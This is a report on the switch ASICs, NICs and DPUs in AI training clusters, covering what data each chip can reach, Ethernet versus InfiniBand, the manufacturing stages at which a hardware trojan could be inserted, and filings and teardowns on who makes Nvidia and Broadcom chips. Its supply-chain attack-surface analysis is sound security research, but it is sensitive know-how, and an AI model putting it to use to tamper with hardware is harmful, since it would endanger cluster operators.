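# Where data-center switch chips, NICs and DPUs are designed and fabricated

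## What do switch chips, NICs and DPUs do, and how is one made?

A large AI cluster fills one or more buildings with accelerators, which are processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs, that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. No single accelerator can train a leading model, so engineers split the work across thousands of them, and the accelerators exchange intermediate results throughout the job. A few kinds of network chip carry this data. A switch ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is the large chip, or package of chips, inside a network switch that chooses a route for each data packet and forwards it. A network interface chip, or NIC, connects a server or an accelerator to the network. A data processing unit, or DPU, is a NIC with its own processor cores. The data center's operator uses those cores to run storage, security and management software separately from the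 host, which is the server that contains the DPU.

Most of the companies that design these chips are "fabless", meaning they don't own the factories that make them. They send finished designs to a foundry, which manufactures silicon wafers for other companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the chips described here. A cluster's owner therefore depends on several firms it has no contract with, and someone at any of them could in principle alter a chip. The harm an altered chip could do depends on where it sits in the data path and what it can reach from there.

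### The path of one block of data

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two networks used in training. The front-end network brings in the training text and carries saved copies of the model, logs and management access. The back-end network, which is more demanding, carries the data accelerators send one another during training.

Suppose the model has two billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After processing its share of the text, each accelerator holds a gradient, which contains one value per parameter giving the direction in which to adjust it. Avesani and colleagues calculate the gradient's size as the number of parameters times the bytes per value, which at two bytes each comes to 4 gigabytes. An operation called an all-reduce adds up all the gradients and gives every copy of the model the sum. The next round can't start until every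 copy has it, so a few slow transfers delay the whole job.

Software on the server first cuts the block up. In an example from Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross*, a 4-gigabyte gradient travels over four channels, each with 1 gigabyte and a connection of its own. The NIC then fetches its piece straight out of the accelerator's memory over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between the parts of a server. The method is remote direct memory access, or RDMA: the NICs at the two ends copy data from one machine's memory into the other's, and neither machine's main processor touches it on the way. Burstein (2025), in *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC*, describes an Nvidia chip that moves 800 gigabits per second, so a gigabyte takes at least 10 milliseconds. (SuperNIC is Nvidia's name for the AI versions of its NICs.)

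The NIC divides the piece into packets, adds an address to each and transmits them over the cable through its SerDes. These are the high-speed circuits at a chip's edge that send and receive data over wires. The cable leads to a leaf switch, in the lower of two layers of switches. The leaf switch's ASIC briefly holds each packet in on-chip memory, reads its address and forwards it to a spine switch in the upper layer, which sends it down to the leaf switch nearest the destination.

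Packets can usually take many routes up through the network. According to *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026), the chip in Nvidia's Ethernet switches compares the queues at all the eligible ports for each packet and uses one of the shortest. Packets from one block therefore take different routes and arrive out of order. As Gilad Shainer of Nvidia explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *Scale Up, Scale Out Get a New Partner*, if packet four arrives first, the receiving NIC writes it directly into the fourth place in the accelerator's memory, without first putting the packets in order.

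In a two-layer network where every leaf switch has as many links up to the second layer as down to NICs, switches with *k* ports can connect up to *k*²/2 endpoints, because each of *k* leaf switches gives half its ports to NICs. Burstein's example is a chip with 512 ports of 100 gigabits per second. Grouped into 64 ports of 800 gigabits, such chips can connect 64²/2 = 2,048 accelerators. If each NIC instead spreads its 800 gigabits over eight parallel networks, or planes, the maximum rises to 512²/2 = 131,072. By this arithmetic, both designs need about one switch ASIC for every 21 accelerators and one NIC for each accelerator.

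All of this happens in the scale-out network, which joins racks across a building. A separate scale-up network inside each rack or pod lets accelerators address one another's memory almost as if it were their own; Shainer puts its bandwidth at ten times that of scale-out. Scale-across networks join buildings or sites so that one training job can run over several of them. Nvidia sells NVLink for scale-up, Quantum InfiniBand and Spectrum-X Ethernet for scale-out, and Spectrum-XGS for scale-across, according to NVIDIA's *The Network Defines the AI Data Center*. The boundaries between these networks can vary. Operators in China, where GPUs are weaker, may extend a scale-up network over two or three racks, Semiconductor Engineering reports.

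### What each chip can reach

The NIC has the most direct access to the model. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* documents the driver that gives a NIC read and write access to GPU memory over both InfiniBand and Ethernet. Weights, gradients and the other working values of training all pass through that memory. Software registers which regions a remote machine may access, but the NIC enforces those permissions, so an altered NIC could ignore them. A server can also limit a device's reach with an IOMMU, a unit in the main processor that checks the addresses a device requests, but the buffers for training traffic have to stay open.

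In some servers, the NIC also connects other parts to each other. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 contains a PCIe switch, and in the GB300 system it has one link to the GPU, one to the CPU and one to a solid-state drive, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA ConnectX-8 SuperNIC PCIe Gen6 800G NIC Detailed* (2025). Data that the GPU reads from that drive passes through the NIC without entering the network.

What a DPU controls depends on how the operator configures it. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, a manual page for its BlueField DPUs, describes a mode in which BlueField-3's processor cores are switched off and the card behaves as an ordinary NIC. In DPU mode, those cores run a virtual switch that manages all network traffic to and from the host. Zero-trust mode is a stricter variant that locks even the host's administrator out of the DPU. In the setup described in NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT)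 with HBN and SNAP* (2026), the DPU also presents a disk elsewhere on the network to the host as a local drive. The host boots from that disk, so whoever controls the DPU can choose what software the host starts.

In Amazon's cloud servers, the keys that encrypt storage and network traffic exist in readable form only in the memory of the Nitro cards, Amazon's own DPUs, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. The main Nitro card also controls a chip on the server's main board that holds the processors in reset until the card has verified their firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine.

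Nvidia's newest rack system, Vera Rubin NVL72, splits the work differently, with ConnectX-9 NICs carrying the customer's training traffic and a BlueField-4 DPU running the infrastructure services. The DPU also configures the NICs over dedicated connections, a feature called BlueField Astra. Nvidia says this is the first time the DPU has controlled all of a compute node's network input and output. The design protects a cloud provider from a hostile customer who rents the whole machine, but it also concentrates a lot of trust in one chip.

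A switch has no such access to memory, but it carries the traffic of many machines and can delay, drop, copy or misdirect it. It can also read any traffic that isn't encrypted. RDMA has no built-in encryption or authentication (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026, *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*), so gradients sent over it are unencrypted unless operators add encryption. High-end NICs can provide it; Burstein lists encryption at full line rate among the functions of ConnectX-8.

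How much encryption slows a system depends on where the data is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that encrypting the traffic among eight GPUs lengthened training steps by 11 to 13 percent in two set-ups and by 24 percent in a third, which used a more compact number format. These figures are for NVLink, the scale-up network, so they are only a loose guide to how much encryption in a NIC would slow the scale-out side.

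Encryption also doesn't hide the addresses, sizes and timing of packets from a switch. Khashab and colleagues could identify a single slow machine in a job from the switch's traffic histograms alone. Network delay by itself can slow training. In one of their tests on conventional Ethernet, competing traffic lengthened a training step from 735 milliseconds to 1.18 seconds.

### Ethernet and InfiniBand

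Two network standards, Ethernet and InfiniBand, compete for the scale-out role. Ethernet is general-purpose, and several vendors make switch chips for it. InfiniBand came out of supercomputing, and almost all the InfiniBand switches in AI clusters now come from Nvidia. InfiniBand was designed to support RDMA, while Ethernet gained it through RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet). The second version of RoCE wraps RDMA operations in ordinary internet packets so that standard equipment can route them.

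The older difference between InfiniBand and Ethernet is flow control, which keeps a fast sender from overwhelming a receiver. An InfiniBand port transmits only when the next port has confirmed, through a system of credits, that it has buffer space. Plain Ethernet drops packets that overflow the buffer and leaves the sender to retransmit them. For RDMA, operators usually turn on a pause mechanism, in which a switch with a filling queue signals its neighbor to stop sending briefly. *Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects* (2026) calls the Ethernet method reactive and says the InfiniBand method avoids overflow from the outset, but warns that InfiniBand can tie the buyer to one vendor.

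InfiniBand and Ethernet differ in what computes the routes. An InfiniBand network has a subnet manager, control software that discovers every device, assigns it an address and sends the switches their routing tables; *Leveraging InfiniBand Controller to Configure Deadlock-Free Routing Engines for Dragonflies* (2025) describes the procedure. Ethernet switches in a data center normally learn routes by exchanging messages with their neighbors. When several routes are equally good, a conventional Ethernet switch picks one by applying a fixed formula to the packet's addresses, so a whole connection stays on one path. This works well with thousands of small connections but badly with a few huge ones. The formula that Inam and colleagues give implies that *N* connections spread at random over *K* equal paths produce on average *N*(*N* − 1)/(2*K*) pairs that share a path. With 16 connections and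 16 paths, an average of 7.5 pairs share a path while other paths sit idle.

Khashab and colleagues compared conventional Ethernet with packet-by-packet routing on NICs rated at 400 gigabits per second. On conventional Ethernet, the median pair of GPUs got 300 gigabits per second and some pairs got only 25. With packet-by-packet routing, 99 percent of pairs got at least 377. The paper describes Nvidia's product, and all but one of its authors list only Nvidia as their employer, so the size of the gap deserves some caution, but the mechanism is well understood. InfiniBand switches also have adaptive routing, and the two standards have largely converged on this point.

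InfiniBand has gone furthest in computing within the network. Its switches can perform the all-reduce through a feature Nvidia calls SHARP. According to *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), the switch intercepts the gradient packets, adds the numbers in its own arithmetic units and returns only the sum, which cuts traffic considerably. The current InfiniBand generation, Nvidia's Quantum-X800, has 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second and includes the fourth version of SHARP. The feature also affects security, because a switch can add only numbers it can read. The gradients must therefore reach it unencrypted or it must hold the key, and an altered switch could return a wrong sum.

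Ethernet and InfiniBand chips share most of their basic parts. Both need rows of SerDes along the edges, fast memory to hold waiting packets, and tables that match addresses to ports. The ConnectX-8 chip, for example, can run either as one 800-gigabit InfiniBand port or as two 400-gigabit Ethernet ports. Scale-up networks overlap in a similar way. Arif Khan of Cadence, a supplier of chip designs, told Semiconductor Engineering that nearly all the rival scale-up protocols use the same 224-gigabit SerDes and differ in the layers above. Neither Ethernet nor InfiniBand requires a special manufacturing process.

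### How a chip is made, and who holds the design

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, made during design, fabrication or packaging. It can be meant to change what the chip computes, make it fail early, leak data, or give an attacker privileges on the machine (Dorschel, Walendy et al., *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026). No software update can remove a trojan, and ordinary testing may not reveal it, because an attacker can design it to stay inactive until a rare condition occurs (*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, 2026). The obstacles an attacker faces vary considerably between manufacturing steps.

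A small team at the design house, the company that designs the chip, starts by defining the architecture, which specifies the number of ports, the size of the packet memory and the chip's functions. No circuits exist yet, so an attacker at this stage would have to pass off a harmful function as a legitimate one in documents that many colleagues read.

In logic design, engineers describe the chip's behavior in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code, and simulate it at length. To add a trojan at this stage, an attacker would need a corrupted design tool or an insider with permission to change the code, and the trojan would have to survive code review and months of verification. The design house holds the code in its most readable form, so an insider would understand exactly what the change did. *SenTrojan* (2026), a paper on sensors whose outline of the supply chain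 applies to chips generally, lists the design insider first among its possible attackers.

No design house designs every part of a chip itself. It licenses some blocks from other companies, such as SerDes and PCIe circuits from suppliers like Synopsys and Cadence, or the Arm processor cores in a BlueField DPU. The licensor has the inner design of its block, but the buyer may receive only a finished layout or encrypted code that it cannot fully inspect. An attacker at the licensor would know little about the surrounding chip, but the same block may go into several customers' chips.

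To turn the logic into a physical layout, software translates the code into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits from a library that the foundry supplies. It then places the cells and draws the wires between them. Some design houses hire a specialist firm for this stage, so that firm also holds the design. Tampering at this stage would require access to the layout files, free space on the chip, and a change small enough to pass the automatic comparison of the layout with the original logic. After the layout checks are complete, the design house sends the layout to the foundry.

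After that transfer, the foundry has the full geometry of the chip, but not the readable code or the explanations behind it. The foundry or a specialist mask shop converts the geometry into masks, which are patterned plates, one or more for each layer of the chip. An attacker at this point must work out what the relevant circuits do, then change the files after the last check that anyone outside would make. Dorschel and colleagues stress that one person with access to the files, at the foundry or on the way to it, might be enough to carry out such an attack.

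Wafer fabrication takes months. The foundry projects the masks' patterns onto a disc of silicon and builds transistors and wires layer by layer. The generation of manufacturing technology it uses is called the process node. Node names such as TSMC's N5 or N3 are labels, not measurements of any part of the chip. An attacker who controlled the process itself could make changes that no drawing would show, but would need deep process knowledge and would risk colleagues noticing the deviation or finding it in yield statistics. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defense exists against an unrestricted malicious foundry.

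The design house can check the finished chips for malicious changes. The detailed method is to grind or etch a chip down and photograph it with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a few from a shipment. X-ray and infrared methods leave the chip intact, but they lack the resolution or require a particle accelerator. Dorschel and colleagues worked from images of chips at 90 down to 28 nanometers and found that changes were hardest to recognize at 28. The network chips in current AI clusters use far finer processes. Software can also search the design data, but *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) reports that leading machine-learning detectors failed on designs of realistic size. Both papers used trojans that researchers made as test cases, so they show that detection is weak but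 don't measure how often anyone attempts such an attack.

The next step is wafer test, in which the foundry or a test company touches each die (a single chip on the wafer) with fine needles and discards the ones that fail. Testers hold test programs and sometimes the secret keys that they write permanently into each chip, but they do not need the layout. Because the circuits are already fixed, a tester could steal keys or set a chip's permanent options wrongly, but could not add logic.

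Packaging mounts the die on a substrate, a small multilayer board, and encloses it so that it can go onto a circuit board. The foundry or an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) such as ASE or Amkor does this work. Some packages join several dies, known as chiplets. The packager has the dies and the package drawings but knows little about the logic inside. A trojan added at this stage would have to be an extra or substituted part that fits the space, draws power unnoticed and connects to the right signals. Final test, often done by the same company, then runs the packaged chip at full speed. This is the last point at which a swapped part might show up as an electrical anomaly. To pass the test, an attacker would need the testers' help or a part that behaves normally.

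Board assembly puts the finished chip onto a NIC card or into a switch, beside memory chips that store its firmware. A contract manufacturer usually does this from board drawings and firmware files, without access to the chip's design. *SenTrojan* counts components added and board wiring altered at this stage as trojans, although they leave the chip untouched. They require physical access and a part that passes inspection by eye or X-ray. Altered firmware is harder to notice, so makers have the chip verify its firmware at every start. On Amazon's main Nitro card, a failed check takes the server out of service at once. But the check begins with code that the factory built permanently into the card's chip, so it can detect tampering with the stored firmware but relies on the chip itself being sound.

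## What do company filings and teardowns show about who makes the chips?

Chip vendors rarely disclose every company and site involved in these manufacturing steps for a given product. Outsiders piece this together from annual reports, vendors' statements about single products, laboratory teardowns, trade press reports and the origin labels on the goods. These sources differ in reliability, but their differences in scope probably cause more mistakes, because an annual report covers a whole company while a teardown covers one chip.

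### What each kind of evidence can prove

Companies listed in the United States file an annual report, called Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. The regulator can punish a company for a materially false statement in it, and investors can sue, so a firm named there as a supplier almost certainly is one. But companies write these passages mainly to warn investors about risks to the business as a whole. They introduce the names with words like "including" or "such as", so a firm that isn't named may still be a supplier, and they seldom say which supplier makes which product.

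A vendor's statement about one product, in a launch announcement or a conference talk, avoids that problem. Vendors have little reason to lie about their foundry, but they often give only a node label such as "5 nanometers", which doesn't identify the foundry because both TSMC and Samsung sell processes under that label. Some statements also come before volume production, when plans can still change.

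In a teardown, a laboratory buys the chip, opens the package and photographs the die. The sizes and spacing of transistors and wires differ between foundries, so specialists can identify the process by comparing the die with chips of known origin. The result doesn't depend on the vendor's disclosures, but it may not apply to later revisions of the chip.

Trade journalists and market analysts often have contacts at packagers and equipment makers, and they may be the only public source on who won a packaging order. Most of those contacts stay anonymous. Journalists and analysts also copy one another, so ten reports of a contract may all come from one original report.

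Origin labels are the easiest evidence to misread, because the country on a package, card or carton may be the place of final assembly. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan makes a die, a packager in Malaysia encloses it, and a factory in Mexico solders it onto a NIC. The NIC might be labeled "Made in Mexico" even though no part of the chip was made there.

Where Broadcom sells its chips also doesn't show where a foundry made the wafers. According to the company's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, title to most of its products passes to the buyer in Penang, Malaysia. Broadcom assigns revenue to regions mainly by the shipping or delivery location that customers specify. In the quarter that ended on May 3, 2026, it assigned 83 percent of product revenue to Asia Pacific.

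### The filings side by side

Three designers of network chips describe their manufacturing in recent annual reports: Broadcom in its *Form 10-K* (2025), NVIDIA in the *Business* section of its 10-K, and Marvell in its *Form 10-K* (2026).

| | Broadcom, year to November 2025 | NVIDIA, year to January 2026 | Marvell, year to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | TSMC, about 95% of outsourced wafers | TSMC and Samsung, no shares given | Foundries mostly in Taiwan; others in China, Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the US |
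| Packaging, assembly and test | TSMC, ASE, Foxconn, Amkor, SPIL | CoWoS for packaging; Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for final products | Subcontractors mostly in Asia and Canada |
| Own factories | Lasers and radio filters | None | None, apart from very limited testing |

Broadcom's 95 percent is the most exact figure in any of these filings. It excludes the wafers that Broadcom makes itself, mainly in Colorado, Pennsylvania and Singapore. Those factories make lasers for optical links and radio filters for phones, using processes that Broadcom wants to keep private. The figure does cover switch ASICs and NIC chips, because they are made in standard CMOS, the usual technology for digital chips, which Broadcom sends to outside foundries.

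Broadcom's filing doesn't settle who makes any particular switch chip, because it counts wafers across the company's whole catalog, which also includes chips for phones, set-top boxes, hard drives and factory equipment. If switch chips took up less than 5 percent of the outsourced wafers, another foundry could in theory make all of them without changing the total. That is very unlikely, because the newest switch chips need advanced processes that few foundries offer, but that evidence comes from outside the filing.

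Broadcom gives the same 95 percent share for the half-year to May 3, 2026. Its annual report for fiscal 2026 is not out yet. The company will announce its results for that year on December 9, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026).

Broadcom also depends on a few firms for materials, including blank wafers, chemicals and ceramic packages. It bought about two-thirds of its manufacturing materials from five unnamed suppliers in fiscal 2025, and more than three-quarters in the first half of fiscal 2026. Some of these suppliers are the only source of the materials they sell.

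Broadcom lists five firms for assembly and test (TSMC, ASE, Amkor, SPIL and Foxconn) but doesn't match any of them to a product. TSMC is also on the foundry list, so it may both fabricate and package some Broadcom chips. ASE, Amkor and SPIL are outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), but Foxconn is best known for assembling finished electronics. Broadcom also sells NIC cards, modules and complete racks, so Foxconn may be listed for work on cards or racks.

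Nvidia names more suppliers, but its list is harder to use for identifying who makes its network chips. It describes the manufacture of its GPUs, central processors, switch chips, NICs and DPUs together in one short passage. There it lists Samsung both as a foundry and, with SK Hynix and Micron, as a memory supplier. Nvidia doesn't say which of its chips Samsung makes, so this filing alone doesn't show whether a given Nvidia switch ASIC comes from TSMC or Samsung.

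Nvidia states that it uses CoWoS packaging, TSMC's method of joining several dies side by side on a fine-wired layer. Its data-center GPUs use CoWoS, but Nvidia also doesn't say whether any network chip needs it. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package what Nvidia calls its final products, which probably means boards, systems and optical modules more than bare chips. Hon Hai trades as Foxconn, so Broadcom and Nvidia share at least that assembler. Nvidia names no OSAT in the passage but may well use one, since it lists these companies only as examples.

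Nvidia says its supply chain is mainly in Asia and that it is expanding into the United States and Latin America. A product's origin label may therefore change in the coming years because a board factory has moved, even though the wafers still come from the same place.

Marvell names countries, whereas the other two name companies. In its description of the business, Marvell places its main assembly and test subcontractors in Taiwan, Canada, Korea, Singapore and China, but in the discussion of risks in the same filing it omits Korea and adds Malaysia. Both lists may be accurate, since each covers only the main or most common locations, but neither is precise enough to trace a part. Marvell adds that the location also varies with the customer, because some of its contracts with the US government and defense contractors restrict foreign production, assembly and testing.

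TSMC is very probably the foundry for Marvell's most advanced designs. In its account of its research, Marvell says it is developing chips on a 1.4-nanometer process it calls A14, which is TSMC's name, and lists two TSMC packaging methods, CoWoS and InFO. Marvell also lists EMIB, an Intel packaging method. The passage concerns large custom processors and technology for future products, so it doesn't show that Intel packages any Marvell switch chip today.

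Cisco designs switch chips for its own equipment and told shareholders that its refreshed networking systems run on its Silicon One chips (Cisco, 2025). *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Cisco's accounts, lists $7.6 billion of purchase commitments with contract manufacturers and suppliers on July 26, 2025, up from $5.2 billion a year earlier. Some of these are multi-year commitments made directly with component suppliers to secure supply and price, so Cisco doesn't leave all the buying to the firms that build its switches. The total shows the scale of Cisco's dependence on outside manufacturers, but not which foundry makes its Silicon One chips.

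Annual reports contain even less information about where design teams work. Broadcom has about 33,000 employees, 57 percent of them in research and development, with a significant majority of those in the United States and India. Nvidia has 31,000 research and development staff out of 42,000 employees, spread over 38 countries. Marvell lists operations in Israel, India, China and Vietnam, among other countries. None of the three companies' reports identify which site designed which chip, so an investigator worried about insiders at the design house can't use them to decide which sites to examine.

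### What a teardown adds

Broadcom's filing makes TSMC the likely manufacturer of Tomahawk 5, a switch ASIC that forwards 51.2 terabits per second. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings, examined the die inside a package with the part number BCM78900B0KFRBG. Its report, *Broadcom BCM78900 StrataXGS Tomahawk 5 Ethernet Switch TSMC N5 HPC FinFET Process*, identifies the foundry for this one chip as TSMC and the process as N5, in a version for high-performance computing. It also records that the previous chip, Tomahawk 4, used TSMC's 7-nanometer process.

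Broadcom's annual report is less specific than the teardown. It doesn't give a process node for Tomahawk 5, and its 95 percent figure leaves room for exceptions. However, only paying clients can check the measurements behind the teardown's result, since TechInsights' free summary gives just the conclusion and a few specifications.

If one sample of a chip such as the Tomahawk 5 comes from TSMC, the other units with the same part number very probably do too. According to company filings, Broadcom designs most of its products for a specific process, typically at one factory or foundry, and qualifying another manufacturer is slow and often expensive. Marvell likewise has most of its products made at only one foundry at a time. The inference is weaker for packaging, because Broadcom doesn't say that it uses only one packager per chip.

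TechInsights calls its work a digital floorplan analysis, which maps the large blocks of a die, such as packet memory, logic and SerDes, and measures the area of each. It doesn't check for tampering. A hardware trojan can be far smaller than those blocks, and Broadcom doesn't publish the layout that inspectors would need for a finer comparison.

### What stays out of public view

A security investigator would want to know more about a network chip in an AI cluster than its foundry and node. Public sources generally don't identify the building that processed the wafers. A foundry that runs one process in two buildings tries to get identical results from both, so a teardown may not show which one made the chip. Public sources also don't identify the shop that made the chip's masks or, in most cases, the sites of wafer test and final test.

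A chip package normally carries a production lot code that the vendor and its suppliers can use to look up the wafer batch, dates and factories. Outsiders can learn very little from the code. A large buyer could request its chips' history as a condition of purchase, but it would have to trust the records or pay for an audit.

### Three grades of confidence

From here on, claims about who makes a chip fall into three grades.

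- A fact is confirmed if the chip's designer, foundry or packager has stated it about that product, or if a laboratory has established it from the physical chip.
- It is reported if a named news outlet or analyst states it about that product, but none of the companies involved has said so publicly and no laboratory has checked.
- It is inferred if nobody has stated it about that product and it follows from something else, such as a company-wide filing, an earlier generation of the chip or a process that only one foundry offers.

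Each grade applies to a single fact about a chip, so the foundry, node, packager and country each need their own. Repeating a report doesn't raise its grade, so twenty articles that trace back to one anonymous source still count as one report. A vendor's statement about a chip that hasn't shipped confirms only the plan. An inference can be stronger than a report. For example, we could safely conclude from the filings and the state of the industry that TSMC makes Broadcom's newest switch chips, even if no journalist had reported it.

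By these rules, the foundry and process of Tomahawk 5 are confirmed. The country is inferred, because TSMC makes most of its advanced wafers in Taiwan but also has factories abroad. This evidence doesn't support a grade for the packager, because Broadcom names five assembly and test firms for the whole company, and the firm that packaged a given Tomahawk 5 may not be among them.

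## Where are Nvidia's InfiniBand and Ethernet chips designed and made?

Most of Nvidia's network chip business began at Mellanox, an Israeli maker of InfiniBand and Ethernet equipment that Nvidia bought in 2020. Nvidia's annual report doesn't list which foundry makes each network chip, so the evidence for individual chips comes from launch announcements, conference talks and the trade press.

### From Mellanox to Nvidia

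TSMC made chips for Mellanox long before Nvidia bought the company. According to The Next Platform, a trade publication, TSMC manufactured the SwitchX switch chip of April 2011, which had 1.4 billion transistors, on a 40-nanometer process. Mellanox later split its switch chips into an InfiniBand line, first called Switch-IB and then Quantum, and an Ethernet line called Spectrum. It disclosed little about the inside of its chips and kept photographs of the dies private so that competitors couldn't study them.

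After the takeover, Nvidia's own engineers began to contribute. Kevin Deierling, a marketing vice president at Nvidia, told The Next Platform that the packet-processing circuits in Spectrum-4, an Ethernet switch chip announced in 2022, were based on Mellanox's designs, while the SerDes came from Nvidia. Those SerDes helped the line go directly from 12.8 terabits per second in Spectrum-3 to 51.2 in Spectrum-4. In *Nvidia Reveals 51Tbps Ethernet Switch*, Wheeler attributes the increase to doubling both the speed of each lane and the number of lanes, which rose to 512. At least two engineering groups therefore worked on the chip, so an investigation of insider threats would need to look beyond the old Mellanox offices.

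Nvidia's newest network chips were developed in Israel, according to three Israeli newspapers that covered the January 2026 launch of Rubin, Nvidia's current AI platform. Four of Rubin's six chips at launch were network chips: the NVLink 6 switch, the ConnectX-9 NIC, the BlueField-4 DPU and the Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch. Calcalist's *Nvidia leans on Israeli R&D in new Rubin AI platform* describes all four as developed in Israel. Globes' *Nvidia CEO presents almost all-Israeli supercomputer* gives the site as Nvidia's center in Yokne'am, in northern Israel. Israel Hayom's *Israeli engineers drive Nvidia's breakthrough AI platform launch* (2026) credits Nvidia's Israeli "development centers", in the plural, so the town is less certain than the country.

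This report grades the Israeli origin of these four chips as "reported". The claim probably means that Israeli teams led the work, not that they did all of it. Israeli newspapers have a reason to stress the local share, and the phrase "developed in Israel" can omit major components designed elsewhere. The BlueField-4 DPU, for example, contains a version of Nvidia's Grace processor with 64 Neoverse V2 cores, which are designed by the British company Arm, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). For the previous generation, Quantum-X800 and ConnectX-8, an Israeli design site is inferred from the chips' Mellanox ancestry.

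### Foundries and nodes by generation

Nvidia counts bandwidth differently for different products, so the table below gives every figure in one direction. Nvidia lists both Quantum-2 and Spectrum-4 at 51.2 terabits per second, but the Quantum-2 figure adds both directions together. Quantum-2 has 64 ports of 400 gigabits per second, so it forwards 25.6 terabits per second, half as much as Spectrum-4. Nvidia quotes NVLink switch bandwidth in terabytes per second, also adding both directions.

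| Chip | Type | Launched | Bandwidth each way | Foundry | Node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-2 | InfiniBand switch | 2021 | 25.6 Tb/s | TSMC (reported) | 7 nm (confirmed) |
| Quantum-X800 | InfiniBand switch | 2024 | 28.8 Tb/s | TSMC (inferred) | Undisclosed |
| Spectrum-4 | Ethernet switch | 2022 | 51.2 Tb/s | TSMC (confirmed) | 4 nm (confirmed) |
| Spectrum-6 | Ethernet switch | 2026 | 102.4 Tb/s | TSMC (inferred) | Undisclosed |
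| ConnectX-7 | NIC | 2021 | 400 Gb/s | TSMC (inferred) | 7 nm (inferred) |
| ConnectX-8 | NIC | 2024 | 800 Gb/s | TSMC (inferred) | Undisclosed |
| ConnectX-9 | NIC | 2026 | 800 Gb/s | TSMC (inferred) | Undisclosed |
| BlueField-3 | DPU | 2021 | 400 Gb/s | TSMC (inferred) | 7 nm (inferred) |
| BlueField-4 | DPU | 2025 | 800 Gb/s | TSMC (inferred) | Undisclosed |
| NVLink switch for Hopper GPUs | Scale-up switch | 2022 | 64 NVLink ports | TSMC (confirmed) | 4N (confirmed) |
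| NVLink switch for Blackwell GPUs | Scale-up switch | 2024 | 28.8 Tb/s | TSMC (confirmed) | 4NP (confirmed) |
| NVLink 6 switch for Rubin GPUs | Scale-up switch | 2026 | 28.8 Tb/s | TSMC (inferred) | Undisclosed |

Quantum-2's foundry and node have different grades because the information comes from different sources. Nvidia's announcement, which survives as MCADCafe's *NVIDIA Quantum-2 Takes Supercomputing to New Heights, Into the Cloud*, describes 57 billion transistors on "7-nanometer silicon" and names no foundry in that description. SiliconANGLE (2021) repeated the node in the same form. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Quantum-2 InfiniBand switch* changes the phrase to TSMC 7-nanometer silicon. TweakTown is very probably right, but the writer may have assumed the foundry.

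Spectrum-4 is better documented. According to Wheeler, Nvidia announced that it would build the 100-billion-transistor chip on the same TSMC 4-nanometer process as its Hopper GPU. The Hopper generation's NVLink switch also uses that process, which PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new GPU is so chonk its interconnect is almost the size* calls 4N. The article lists the switch at 25 billion transistors and mentions an earlier 18-port NVLink switch on TSMC's 12-nanometer process. Converge Digest lists the Blackwell generation's NVLink switch at 50 billion transistors on 4NP, a later version of the process. These details come from coverage of Nvidia's launches, so they confirm only what Nvidia planned at the time. Nvidia is unlikely to have quietly moved to another foundry later, because that would have required a new physical design.

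According to Enterprise Networking Planet's *Nvidia's Quantum-2 Comes with NIC or BlueField-3 DPU*, servers connected to Quantum-2 through either ConnectX-7 or BlueField-3. Nvidia introduced both alongside the 7-nanometer switch, so they are likely 7-nanometer chips too.

It is harder to tell where the newer chips are made. Nvidia's hardware manual for Spectrum-6 lists a 256-megabyte packet buffer, and ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 with 64 Arm Cores and 800G Networking Announced for 2026* (2025) relays a count of 126 billion transistors for the DPU. Burstein's slides on ConnectX-8 describe its processor cores and memory system. None of these documents gives a process node for the network chip.

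The main evidence that TSMC makes these newer chips is that it made every chip in the table with a known foundry, as well as Mellanox's SwitchX in 2011. Changing foundry would also mean redoing the SerDes, which are among the hardest circuits on the chip and are tuned to one foundry's transistors. Shainer (2025) reports in *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories* that the optical parts in Nvidia's photonic switches use a TSMC process. Those parts are separate dies, though, so TSMC could make them even if another foundry makes the switch chip.

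The Blackwell NVLink switch may indicate which process node Quantum-X800 uses. Nvidia introduced both chips in 2024, and both have a bandwidth of 28.8 terabits per second, which the NVLink switch provides through 72 ports of 400 gigabits per second. If the chips share their SerDes, Quantum-X800 probably also uses a 4-nanometer TSMC process. Equal bandwidth doesn't prove that they do, so the table lists the node as undisclosed.

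A laboratory could settle these questions by examining the dies, and some analyses of this kind are available to paying clients. Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA Mellanox MT28942A0 Chip Level Teardown Analysis* (2025) includes an estimate of the fabrication node for an older Mellanox Ethernet controller. The firm also sells Bai's *Teardown Analysis for Nvidia C8240 SuperNIC*, on a ConnectX-8 card, but the report's public description covers the components, power supply and cooling, not the process used to make the main chip.

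### One NIC for both networks

A buyer can move from Nvidia's InfiniBand to its Ethernet without changing the NIC chip. ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips conference in August 2025 that ConnectX-8 is designed for both Quantum-X InfiniBand and Spectrum-X Ethernet. Burstein presented the same block diagram for both uses, with a single RDMA engine.

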